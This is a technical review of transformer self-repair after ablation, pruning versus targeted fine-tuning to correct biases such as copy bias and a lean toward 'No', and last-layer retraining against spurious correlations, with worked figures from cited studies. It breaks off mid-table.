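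Part of the effect is simple arithmetic. Before computing the final scores, a transformer divides the running sum by a number S that is proportional to the sum's length. Removing a head usually makes the sum shorter, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything left in the sum counts for more:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × (original score) + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect)

With an original score of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio of 1.02, the change is 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale is enough to produce the repair in the example above. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider the figure only a rough indication.

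Removing a head also changes the output of other components. Some neurons normally cancel part of what an earlier head writes, and they cancel less once that head is gone. In over 40% of the cases examined in Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in its layer made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect. Different neurons did this on different prompts.

Copy suppression works in the same way, since there is nothing to suppress unless a word has been copied. When McDougall and colleagues removed GPT-2 Small's three name movers, the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the repair by later heads. Backup heads, which normally pay less attention to a name that the name movers have already copied, also contributed by copying the name themselves.

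Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of what is called "self-repair" is opposition that existed before the damage, rather than a reaction to it. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion weights whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues reduced these neurons' true-or-false signal in steps, from its normal strength (λ = 1) through zero to its full reverse (λ = −1), and measured what 81 later components contributed to the verdict at each step.

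A component that came into play only after the signal was lost would contribute a constant amount at first and then jump. Instead, 68 of the 81 followed a straight line,

contribution = constant + γλ

and γ was negative for 52 of them. These components push against the neurons' signal in the intact model and push less as it weakens. Since the researchers chose candidates whose weights favour or suppress words to do with truth and falsehood, the proportion of 52 in 81 says little about components in general. But seven of ten later heads in GPT-2 Small's names circuit followed the same rule, all with negative slopes. L10H7 had by far the steepest, at −0.89, seven times the next.

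Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they examined to rescaling. The 30% estimate concerns a different quantity, so their result doesn't refute it. They also reversed a signal instead of deleting it, which doesn't necessarily shorten the running sum.

### What self-repair does to net benefit

Self-repair causes problems when a developer uses separate measurements to decide whether to prune several components. It isn't a problem when the developer prunes only one head, because the pruned model will repair itself as it did when the head was tested.

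Suppose that a copying head adds 1.0 to the right answer's score and a suppressing head removes 70% of whatever the copying head adds, leaving 0.3 in the intact model. Removing only the copying head lowers the score by 0.3, and removing only the suppressing head raises it by 0.7. Removing both lowers it by 0.3, because the suppressing head has nothing to suppress once the copying head is gone. Adding the two separate effects would wrongly predict a rise of 0.4.

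Backup heads can cause the opposite error. If either of two heads can do a job alone, each looks dispensable when tested singly, but pruning both removes the ability. In their search for harmful heads, Nguyen and colleagues tested pairs and triples together instead of adding up separate results. A developer who prunes heads one by one can get the same protection by remeasuring all the remaining heads after each removal.

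### What to put in the head's place

The value that replaces a head's output can matter as much as self-repair. Li and Janson compared several replacements for every attention head and MLP block of GPT-2 Small on the names test. To find the best constant for each component, they started from its average output and adjusted that value by gradient descent. If another replacement does more damage than this constant, the extra damage comes from misleading information that the replacement inserts.

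They also compared each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from a test-specific replacement, which swaps a component's output for its output on the same sentence with different names. This replacement keeps the sentence structure and removes only the names.

| Replacement | Damage with best constant, as share of damage with this replacement (median component) | Rank correlation with tailored replacement |
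|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Average output | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Output on another random prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Best constant | 100% | 0.907 |

Zeroing thus overstates the median component's importance about ninefold. It can also understate a component's importance. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing sometimes raised the right token's score even when the head had supported that token. No later component could have responded, so the rescaling must have caused the increase.

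Less obviously, replacing each head's output with its average removes different amounts of signal from different heads. Ahmad and colleagues compared a name mover's average output with its outputs on a sentence and on the same sentence with the names swapped. The average fell outside the range between those two outputs for 8% of sentence pairs with one name mover and for 40% with another.

These results suggest a variant of pruning in which the developer replaces an unwanted head's output with a fixed vector instead of zero. Adding the vector takes almost no compute when the model runs. If zeroing the head does harm and using a fixed vector does not, the model depended on the head's usual level of output but not on the information in it. The developer would have to choose the vector based on how accurately the model answers, then check it on held-out data.

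### Larger models

L10H7 is an unusually clear case. McDougall and colleagues found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker ones in Pythia. In Llama models they found heads whose output tends to lower the scores of the tokens they attend to, but none as clear as L10H7. Elsewhere, suppression seems to be more mixed with other functions. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) reports that when a language model has to list several answers to one question without repeating any, attention lowers the scores of answers already given. Most heads in that study raise the scores of some tokens and lower those of others, so pruning one would remove both functions.

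Self-repair also changes with model size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) used the names test on six Pythia models. In each model, they switched off or weakened heads that copy the right name to cut those heads' direct contribution to the margin by about 0.8, then measured how far the margin fell.

| Weights | Contribution removed | Fall in margin | Share that reached the output |
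|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | −8% |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | −28% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | −4% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 54% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 68% |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 68% |

In the three smallest models, the margin rose slightly. These heads contribute substantially to the right answer, but anyone who looked only at the output would have concluded that they do a little harm. To confirm that other heads had compensated for the loss, Gupta and colleagues held the suppressing heads and the main backup heads at their normal outputs. The margin in the smallest model then fell by 0.73.

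One reason for the difference is that the larger models have less suppression to release. Two suppressing heads lowered the margin by about 25% of its final value in the smallest model and about 5% in the largest. Backup heads still helped in the model with 12 billion weights, where holding 34 of them at their normal outputs made the margin fall by a further 0.30. But the combined response of the remaining heads made up for much less of the loss than in the small models.

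The pattern also appeared when the researchers damaged the copying heads by rounding their weights to 4 bits, a common way to make models smaller. The share of the damage that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the largest. In OPT, an older model family from Meta, it rose from 41% in the smallest model tested to 98% in the largest. Removing a head may therefore noticeably harm a larger model even if removing a similar head from a small model does no visible harm.

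This seems to conflict with the strong opposition that Ahmad and colleagues found in models of 7 to 9 billion weights, possibly because the two studies used different tasks and looked at different parts of the network. Gupta and colleagues counted only two heads per model as suppressors, whereas most of the opposing components in the other study were neurons. Larger models may rely more on neurons for suppression, but neither study tested this or included a model with more than 12 billion weights.

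## Biased answers: pruning neurons compared with fine-tuning heads

A language model can favor certain answers regardless of the question. For example, it may repeat an answer it has just seen or say "No" too often. Two groups of researchers have traced biases like these to particular components and address them in different ways. One group prunes neurons, without further training. The other fine-tunes the attention heads it considers responsible so that they attend to something else.

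### Measuring a neuron's influence

Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025) worked on multiple-choice questions in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*. Unlike most pruning methods, which remove the least important parts of a network, theirs removes neurons that matter most, because they suspect that some of these reflect patterns in the training data that make the model confident without making it right.

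They measure influence with integrated gradients, a method that researchers first developed to find out which parts of an input a network's output depends on. Ali and colleagues apply it to a neuron's own weights. For simplicity, treat these as a single number w, and let M be the score of the answer that the model favours. Then

influence = w × (average slope of M as the weight goes from 0 to w)

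In practice, a program sets the weight to evenly spaced values between zero and w, computes how fast M changes with the weight at each value, and averages the results.

A single slope can be misleading. Suppose M rises by 1 as the weight goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, and the trained weight is 2. The slope at the trained weight is zero, which makes the neuron appear to have no effect. Integrated gradients instead uses the average slope between 0 and 2, which is 0.5, so the influence is 2 × 0.5 = 1. M would fall by the same amount if the weight were set to zero. The influence and the fall in M always match when only one neuron's weight varies, because the slopes between zero and the trained weight add up to the total change in M. Integrated gradients therefore estimates the effect of ablating the neuron.

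This scoring method is much faster than ablation because one calculation gives the slopes for all neurons. Scoring the 352,256 neurons of Llama-2-7B took 4.4 seconds per example. Given that speed, the program probably scales many neurons together. If so, each neuron's score is a share of their joint effect and may differ from the effect of ablating that neuron alone.

M is the score of the model's favoured answer, whether or not that answer is right. A neuron with high influence strongly supports that answer, which helps on most questions, so finding the harmful neurons takes a second step.

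### Ten labelled examples

Ali and colleagues average each neuron's influence over ten randomly chosen examples and rank the neurons within each layer. They then prune one layer at a time, removing the top 5% of its neurons in one version, the top 10% in another, and so on up to 40%. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so this gives 256 pruned versions. They keep the version that answers the most questions correctly.

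Ali and colleagues describe their method as working without labelled data, but this is true only of the ranking. The search that chooses the layer measures accuracy on the same ten examples, so it needs their correct answers. Labelling ten examples takes little work, but a developer with no labels can't choose the layer.

Picking the best of 256 versions on ten questions also risks overfitting. On SST2, a set of sentences to classify as positive or negative, the intact model got two of the ten wrong, and pruning layer 10 fixed both. That is little evidence by itself, but the error rate on 872 separate test sentences also fell, from about 11% to 6.5%. Results were also fairly stable across different sets of ten examples. In five such runs with Llama-3.1-8B on yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), accuracy averaged 82.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.65 points, compared with 75.2% for the intact model.

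The choice of the ten examples matters more when the developer selects them by difficulty. With ten BoolQ questions that the intact model already answered correctly, accuracy rose to 85.3%, and with ten that it got wrong, to only 79.8%. On SST2, ten wrongly answered examples produced a pruned model that did worse than the intact one. The 85.3% result is odd because the intact model already had a perfect score on those ten questions, so the search could only reject harmful versions and choose among ties. Either the ranking of neurons accounts for most of the gain on BoolQ, or the choice among ties was lucky.

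### Where pruning fell short of fine-tuning

The study compares the pruned Llama-2-7B with the same model after random pruning and after ordinary fine-tuning of all its weights.

| Accuracy (%) | SST2 | BoolQ | NLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 88.6 | 70.5 | 63.1 |
| Random neurons pruned | 88.7 | 70.5 | 63.2 |
| Influential neurons pruned | 93.5 | 78.1 | 63.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 96.7 | 88.8 | 90.1 |
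| Training examples available for fine-tuning | 67,300 | 9,430 | 393,000 |

Pruning closed 61% of the gap to fine-tuning on SST2, 42% on BoolQ and less than 3% on NLI (natural language inference), where the model decides whether a premise makes a hypothesis true, false or neither.

Fine-tuning had thousands of times more data than pruning, but more data would probably not have helped pruning. Accuracy was slightly lower with 20 examples than with ten on both SST2 and BoolQ, and with Llama-3.1-8B, a hundred BoolQ examples did no better than ten. Pruning quickly reaches its limit because it involves so few choices. Ali and colleagues fine-tuned on the complete training sets, so their results don't show how well fine-tuning would work for a developer who has only ten examples.

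The experiments don't settle why pruning did so little for NLI. One plausible explanation is that pruning can only bring out an ability the model already has. Llama 2 presumably learned to recognise praise and complaint from ordinary text, but NLI depends on where a particular dataset draws the line between "false" and "neither". The prompt offered the options "true, false, or unclusive", the last apparently a misspelling of "inconclusive". Fine-tuning on 393,000 labelled pairs can teach a model how to use that third option, but deleting neurons can't. Five steering methods, which adjust a model's internal activity while it runs, also got no higher than 64.2% on NLI, which fits this explanation.

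But the same pruning raised Qwen2.5-7B from 65.7% to 70.5% on NLI, so the explanation can't be that pruning never works on NLI. Part of the gap may also come from the fine-tuned model learning patterns specific to the dataset, because its training and test questions came from the same source. Testing both models on NLI questions from another source would help show how much of the gap this explains.

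The random control shows that the gains come from the particular neurons removed, but not that these neurons are shortcuts, as the researchers believe. They could be useful parts that happen to interfere with one task. The control is also easy to beat, because removing random neurons from a single layer evidently hardly matters. On the three newer models in the study, random pruning left accuracy unchanged to two decimals in 12 of 18 comparisons. The method removes many neurons, about 3,600 from one layer for SST2 and about 5,000 for BoolQ at the best settings for Llama-3.1-8B, and the developer has to repeat the procedure for each new task.

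### Neurons that copy an answer from the prompt

In *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, Ali, Wolf and Titov (2026), from the same group, found a set of neurons that they could remove once for many tasks. A few solved examples in a prompt can often teach a model a task. In "Dolphin → 2, Beautiful → 5, Octopus →", the numbers count vowels, so the right answer is 3, but models sometimes copy 2 or 5 from the examples. To find the neurons responsible, they generated 400 such prompts and used 300 to score neurons by integrated gradients. This time the score used labels, measuring how much a neuron shifts probability from the right answer to the copied ones. They used the other 100 prompts to choose a layer and the share of its neurons to remove, between 1% and 10%.

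The right answer never appears among the examples in these prompts, so copying from them is always wrong, whereas copying was always right in the names test. A neuron whose copying is useful in ordinary text would look harmful here, so whether pruning helps overall depends on how the pruned models perform on other tasks.

They did well on other tasks of the same form. Without choosing neurons again, the researchers tested the models on 18 tasks such as forming plurals, naming capitals and changing letters to capitals. They also fine-tuned three models on vowel counting, trying 27 combinations of training settings. With two examples in the prompt, average accuracy on the language tasks was as follows:

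| Model | Intact | Fine-tuned on vowel counting | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 31% | 31% | 44% |
| Bloom-560M | 42% | 41% | 53% |
| OPT-1.3B | 30% | 30% | 42% |

Here pruning does better than fine-tuning with the same source of data, but the comparison favors pruning. Fine-tuning on vowel counting teaches a model to count vowels, and a developer who wanted better plurals would fine-tune on plurals. Pruning has the advantage when the developer doesn't know which tasks users will bring, provided the tasks share a fault.

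Pruning random neurons can produce part of the gain. In GPT-2 Small, with one example in the prompt, pruning the chosen neurons raised accuracy at capitalizing letters from 24% to 53%, while pruning an equal share of random neurons raised it to 34%. In most other comparisons, random pruning made little difference.

The pruned models could still copy when the task required it. Llama 3.1 retrieved facts from long texts with 98.4% accuracy before pruning and 98.2% after. Ali and colleagues call the side effects minimal, which was true for most models, but the perplexity of Llama-3-8B on ordinary text rose from 5.18 to 5.82. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so the loss rose by ln(5.82/5.18), or about 0.12. That is roughly ten times the amount by which the suppressing head L10H7 reduces GPT-2 Small's loss. The same pruned model stayed within 0.3 percentage points of its original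 scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have missed the damage.

### Fine-tuning the heads that attend to "No"

Yu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment*, treated a different bias. They gave four models of 7 to 8 billion weights a question and a proposed answer, with the instruction to reply "Yes" or "No". The models rejected many answers that were right. Yu and colleagues suspected heads that attend to the word "No" in the instruction whatever the question is. They score each head by

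negative attention score = Σ (A_yes + A_no) × log(A_no / A_yes)

where A_yes and A_no are the weights that the head puts on the two words, and the sum runs over all positions after the instruction. The first factor picks out heads that attend to the answer options at all, and the second favours those that prefer "No". At one position, a head with weights of 0.30 on "No" and 0.10 on "Yes" scores 0.40 × ln 3 = 0.44. A head with 0.003 and 0.001 has the same preference but scores only 0.004.

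Between 74% and 80% of the hundred highest-scoring heads overlapped across questions that require several facts, mathematics and logic puzzles. This suggests that their preference for "No" doesn't depend much on the question.

Yu and colleagues took questions that a model could answer correctly when asked directly, and added the right answer to each as a proposed answer. They trained on the cases where the model still replied "No". They adjusted at most 30 heads, one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring. In each head they changed only the weights that determine where it attends and left what it passes on from there unchanged, whereas pruning the head would have removed both.

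The correct reply to every training question is "Yes", so careless training would simply teach the model to say "Yes" to everything. The procedure has three safeguards against this, all of which use examples held back from training:

- It stops training a head when the head's score or the total over all heads no longer falls, or when the head's score drops below 0.5.
- It restores the head's old weights if either its score or the total ends up higher than before.
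- It stops altogether once the total falls below the lowest value found on questions that the model had correctly answered with "Yes".

### Removing a bias or offsetting it

Despite these safeguards, Llama-3-8B answered "Yes" to most questions on school arithmetic. The test set, a rephrased version of GSM8K, has 1,001 questions with a correct proposed answer and 999 with a wrong one. Recall, the share of correct answers that the model accepted, rose from 0.34 to 0.84. Accuracy rose only from 0.537 to 0.545, barely above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

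Yu and colleagues emphasise that F1 rose from 0.43 to 0.65. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of "Yes" replies that are correct. But a model that always said "Yes" would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, so a rise in F1 alone doesn't show whether the model has become more accurate or just says "Yes" more often.

A standard calculation from signal detection theory, which is not in the study, can. Suppose that the model has some internal confidence in each proposed answer and says "Yes" when it exceeds a threshold. Suppose also that confidence follows one bell curve for right answers and another, with a lower average and the same width, for wrong ones. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

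separation = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Lowering the threshold raises both shares but leaves the separation unchanged. A model that has become better at telling right from wrong has a larger separation.

The share of wrong answers accepted can be calculated from the reported recall, precision and numbers of questions. MuSiQue, the second test set below, contains questions that require several facts from an accompanying text.

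| Llama-3-8B | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, before | 33.6% | 23.7% | 53.7% | 0.29 |
| Arithmetic, after | 83.8% | 74.2% | 54.5% | 0.34 |
| MuSiQue, before | 55.5% | 9.1% | 72.0% | 1.47 |
| MuSiQue, after | 68.3% | 15.5% | 75.7% | 1.49 |

The separation hardly changed in either case, and chance could easily account for the differences. Fine-tuning the heads moved the threshold but didn't make the model noticeably better at recognising right answers.

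Yu and colleagues argue that their method does more than push the model towards "Yes", because it changes wrong "No" replies more often than right ones. On MuSiQue, it changed 14% to 39% of Llama's wrong "No" replies to "Yes", compared with 0% to 14% of its right ones, depending on whether the model knew the answer and how confident it was. On arithmetic, the ranges were much closer, at 63% to 72% for wrong replies and 52% to 63% for right ones. But lowering the threshold for "Yes" would produce this pattern on its own. If the model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, a larger share of the right answers it rejects will lie just below the threshold, where replies change first.

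The treatment offset the bias, but whether that helps depends on how well the model can already judge answers. On MuSiQue, the model could judge answers fairly well but accepted too few, and the new threshold raised accuracy by 3.7 points. On arithmetic, it could hardly judge answers without working through the problem, so the new threshold replaced one kind of error with another. A developer could also move the threshold by adding a constant to the score of "Yes" before the model replies. This is a natural first thing to try because it needs no training and is easy to undo.

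The choice of heads affected the size of the shift. Yu and colleagues repeated the procedure with random heads on four models and five test sets, and the heads chosen by their score gave higher recall in all 20 comparisons. Accuracy was higher with the chosen heads in nine comparisons, higher with random heads in ten, and equal in one. Targeting the heads thus made the models say "Yes" more often, but overall it didn't make more of their replies correct. It did little harm to other abilities, and Llama's accuracy when solving the arithmetic problems itself was 32.9% before the treatment and 32.5% after.

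### Knowing where a fault lies and knowing where to fix it

Fine-tuning only selected heads relies on the assumption that a behaviour is best corrected where it arises. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption for facts stored in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights. They used causal tracing, which disrupts the model's knowledge and then finds which layers can restore it. For example, GPT-J completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" with probability 0.923, but adding random noise to the words "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The experimenter then copies the values of a few neighbouring layers from the undisturbed run into the disturbed one. If the probability recovers, those layers carry the information.

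For 652 facts, Hase and colleagues compared these tracing results with attempts to overwrite each fact with a false one by making a small change to a single MLP layer. Edits generally did not work better where tracing had located the fact. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual choice for such edits, and near zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

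These two percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat. The edits achieved more than 96% of the possible change at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from failures in that layer, which left tracing little to explain. But the conclusion also held for other methods, including fine-tuning one or five layers, where success varied more for other reasons and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was hardly more useful when the aim was to erase a fact, although one might expect location to matter most for that.

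Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information gathered in others. Many layers could store a given fact, but only some do, so training can produce the wanted behaviour by changing a part that had nothing to do with the original fault. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) gives an example where the best possible edits at random locations worked as well as training the full model. A successful repair is therefore weak evidence that the repaired part caused the fault.

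This is a bigger problem for targeted fine-tuning than for pruning. Ablating a component to test it is the same operation as pruning it, so the effect on held-out data shows directly whether pruning works. In the multiple-choice study, the researchers followed this logic. They used influence only to choose candidate neurons, then tried removing them in every layer. In some layers, the most influential neurons were essential.

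The components that matter for a task can also change during fine-tuning. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B in three ways: training all weights, only the 800 weight matrices that seemed most important for the task, or 800 random matrices. They wanted to improve one task while preserving performance on another. On arithmetic, both restricted versions beat full fine-tuning, but the matrices chosen for importance did no better than the random ones, and none of the three methods raised accuracy above its starting level. Training fewer weights seems to have helped, regardless of which ones. When the researchers trained all the weights, the set of important attention components changed considerably during training, so a selection made at the start froze components that the task would later have used.

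MLP layers changed less, and locating the relevant matrices helped somewhat more there. Chen and colleagues also trained the model to give wrong answers to questions about hazardous biology, which rely mostly on knowledge in MLP layers. The model got 73.6% wrong with located matrices and 71.6% with random ones. For a pattern-copying skill that relies on attention, the figures were 95.5% and 95.2%.

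*Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) reports a clearer advantage for located components over randomly selected ones in removing hazardous knowledge, as long as the number of components is small or moderate. The advantage shrinks with larger numbers because a random selection then also includes many of the relevant ones. Yu and colleagues adjusted at most 30 heads, which may be one reason their choice of heads affected recall.

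Chen and colleagues found a way to select components that clearly worked better on arithmetic. They fine-tuned all the weights, identified the components that mattered in the resulting model, then returned to the original model and trained only those. This improved both the arithmetic and the task they wanted to preserve, but choosing the components requires a full fine-tuning run. They suggest that the loss gradients at the start of training might be used to predict the same components with less computation.

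## Classifiers that rely on misleading cues: deleting features or retraining

A fault is easier to locate when researchers have planted its cause themselves. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) introduced Waterbirds, a set of pictures made by pasting cut-out birds onto photographs of places. A classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In all but 240 of the 4,795 training pictures, waterbirds appear against water and landbirds against land, so the background predicts the right answer 95% of the time. A classifier that relies on the background will do well in training but misclassify a duck in a forest as a landbird.

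Average accuracy hardly reflects this fault. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a standard image network on Waterbirds and got 98.1% of pictures right, with the same mix of backgrounds as in training. But the two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups, and on one of these the network managed only 74.9%. The larger of the two mismatched groups has just 184 training pictures, so a classifier can get a quarter of that group wrong and lose only about one point of average accuracy. Researchers therefore report

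worst-group accuracy = the lowest accuracy on any single group

which is 74.9% here.

### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of such a network computes a weighted sum of features that earlier layers extract from the picture. Suppose one feature measures how much the bird looks like a waterbird and another measures how much the background looks like water. With a weight of 1 on each, a waterbird that scores 0.6 on the first and −1 on the second gets a total of −0.4, and the network classifies it as a landbird. If the weight on the background were 0.2, the total would be 0.4 and the network would classify the bird correctly.

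Kirichenko and colleagues changed only these weights. They trained the whole network in the ordinary way, discarded the last layer and froze the rest. They then built a small balanced set from separate validation pictures, keeping all of the smallest group and drawing the same number of pictures at random from each of the others. They trained a new last layer from scratch on this set, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. They did this for ten random draws and averaged the weights.

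The main rival was a method that trains the whole model for the worst group, by giving more weight during training to the groups on which the model does badly. It needs to know the group of every training picture, whereas last-layer retraining needs this only for the validation pictures. The researchers compared the methods on Waterbirds and three other collections:

| Worst-group accuracy (average accuracy) | Ordinary training | Whole model trained for the worst group | Last layer retrained |
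|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% (98.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) | 92.9% (94.2%) |
| Hair colour in photographs; the cue is gender | 46.9% (95.3%) | 88.9% (92.9%) | 88.3% (91.3%) |
| Relation between two sentences; the cue is words like "never" | 65.9% (82.8%) | 77.7% (81.4%) | 74.7% (82.1%) |
| Toxic comments; the cue is a mention of a social group | 55.6% (92.1%) | 69.9% (88.9%) | 70.1% (87.2%) |

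Last-layer retraining roughly matched the more resource-intensive method on three of the four datasets. Its small lead on Waterbirds is weak evidence that it works better, because it trained on validation images that the other method used only to choose settings.

Retraining lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 98.1% to 94.2%. When pictures are mixed in the same proportions as in training, using the background helps on balance, so retraining makes the classifier worse. Retraining would raise overall accuracy if more than about a fifth of the pictures had mismatched backgrounds. This rough estimate assumes that both mismatched groups have the worst-group accuracy, in which case retraining gains 18 points on mismatched pictures and loses about 5 on the rest.

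### Why new weights were enough

The repair could work only if the network had learned to recognise the birds. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with plain grey. A network trained on the usual data, in which 95% of the backgrounds matched the bird, scored 93.7% on its worst group, up from 73.8% with the original backgrounds. A network trained without any mismatched pictures scored 94% on grey backgrounds, but only 38.4% on the ordinary test. A network trained only on grey backgrounds scored 95.5%, so the misleading cue had reduced the networks' ability to recognise birds very little.

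These networks were pretrained on a large general collection of photographs, which may have taught them a good deal about birds. The researchers could still usually recover the useful features from networks without pretraining, except when the misleading cue was perfectly reliable and far simpler than the real task, as with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck.

In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) trace why training led the classifier to rely so heavily on the background, even though the bird features were there, to the size of the features. Training a last layer tends towards the smallest weights that separate the classes, as measured by the sum of the squared weights. A feature that varies five times as much as another needs only a fifth of the weight for the same effect on the score,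 so it adds only a twenty-fifth as much to that sum. Misleading cues such as backgrounds often vary a lot, so using them adds little to the sum.

The proposed remedy, whitening, rescales the features before training the last layer so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. It requires no group labels. In an artificial test, the misleading cue agreed with the right answer 90% of the time and varied five times as much as the useful one. Whitening brought worst-group accuracy close to 100% when there were fewer irrelevant features than training examples, and it still helped a lot when there were more.

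Whitening also enlarges directions that contain little except noise, so Holstege and colleagues use a corrected estimate of the variances. The method depends on the misleading cue varying more than the useful feature. If the useful feature varies more, whitening removes an advantage that feature should have kept.

### When last-layer retraining falls short

Some earlier researchers had found that retraining the last layer helped even when the retraining data was as unbalanced as the original training set, which suggested that the procedure itself was beneficial. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) tested this by varying the ratio of small to large groups from 1:20 to 1:1, separately for the two stages of training, while holding the amount of data constant. Retraining brought significant gains only when the second-stage data was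 better balanced than the first-stage data. The result was also close to that of training a whole model on data with the same balance. The benefit thus comes from the balanced data, and the advantage of retraining only the last layer is that it needs so little of this data.

Even a few mismatched examples, in which the misleading cue doesn't go with its usual label, can be hard to get. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared several remedies under conditions they consider realistic for fields like medicine, with little data and a strong misleading cue also present in the validation set. People often can't label the groups by hand, and an automatic tool for finding them performed poorly when the mismatched groups were very small. Having so few mismatched examples also made the choice of settings unreliable.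 With ten such examples and a true accuracy of 80%, for instance, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 13 points. The most consistent method adds artificially altered images to the training data and was the only one that didn't need group labels.

Balancing the groups also doesn't guarantee that each one is representative. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that last-layer retraining did much worse on coloured digits when the make-up of the minority group changed after training. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can improve results for the worst-performing group but leaves the classifier susceptible to misleading cues.

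A different failure occurs when the features themselves mix the bird with the background. For each feature, many image networks produce a map of how strongly it responds at each place in the picture, then reduce that map to its average. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, found that single places in a map usually responded to either the useful or the misleading part of the picture, but that the average combined the two.

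Combining features can sometimes separate the bird from the background even when each feature mixes the two. For example, if one feature is 0.7 × bird + 0.3 × background and another is 0.4 × bird + 0.6 × background, then twice the first minus the second equals the bird. This works only if the proportions differ between features and stay the same from picture to picture, and the subtraction more than doubles any independent noise in the two features.

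Chew and Wang measured how much of a network's output depended on the useful part of a picture by swapping each part in turn for the same part of another picture. In pictures that joined a photograph to a handwritten digit, the misleading cue, the photograph's share was 69.9% after ordinary training and 81.6% after last-layer retraining. They then changed the architecture, replacing the plain average over places in the picture with a small attention module that weights the places separately for each picture. Training only this module and the last layer on balanced data raised the photograph's share to 95.2%, compared with 95.6% for a network trained without the misleading cue.

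The gains in accuracy were smaller. For networks trained on Waterbirds from random starting weights, accuracy on mismatched pictures was as follows:

| Training | Accuracy on mismatched pictures |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.4% |
| Last layer retrained | 73.3% |
| New pooling and last layer trained | 74.6% |
| Whole model trained for the worst group | 76.7% |

When the model hadn't first been trained on general photographs, last-layer retraining closed less than two thirds of the gap to training the whole model. The new pooling added only 1.3 points here, and between 1.2 and 4.0 points on five other collections. It gave no advantage on coloured digits, where the cue and the shape occupy the same place. Retraining the last block of filters as well as the last layer adjusted more weights than the new pooling but helped less, so the pooling's extra weights alone don't explain its improvement.

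A new classifier can also be trained on an earlier layer, which amounts to pruning the later layers and retraining the output. Uselis and Oh (2025) tested this in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*. Using only the original, unbalanced training data, they reached a worst-group accuracy of 87.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 79.4% for a retrained last layer, and 82.0% compared with 56.0% on hair colour. They needed validation data from outside the training distribution to choose the layer. With plenty of balanced data, the two methods performed almost equally on Waterbirds, at 94.0% and 93.9%. The last layer's features therefore still contained enough information about the birds, but a new classifier needed balanced data to use it well.

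### Deleting features that a person judges irrelevant

All these repairs need some examples in which the misleading cue points to the wrong answer. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tackled a case with no such examples. They trained a classifier on the internal activity of a small language model, Pythia-70M, to tell professors from nurses in short biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so classifying by gender fit the labels as well as classifying by profession.

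Their procedure, SHIFT, replaces the missing examples with human judgement. It relies on sparse autoencoders, additional networks that rewrite a vector of internal activity as a sum of a few features drawn from a large collection:

activity ≈ constant + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

where each v is a fixed direction and each f says how active that feature is, usually zero. The researchers estimated how much each feature affected the classifier's output, again by integrated gradients, and found 67 that mattered. They looked at the texts that activated each one and judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, such as features that promote words associated with women. They set these 55 to zero. As an optional last step, they trained the classifier further on the same one-sided data, with the features still deleted.

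The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Accuracy for gender is how often the person's gender matched the one that went with the predicted profession in training, so a classifier that ignores gender would score 50%. Because the four groups are the same size, the last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

| | Profession | Gender | Male professors and female nurses | Female professors and male nurses |
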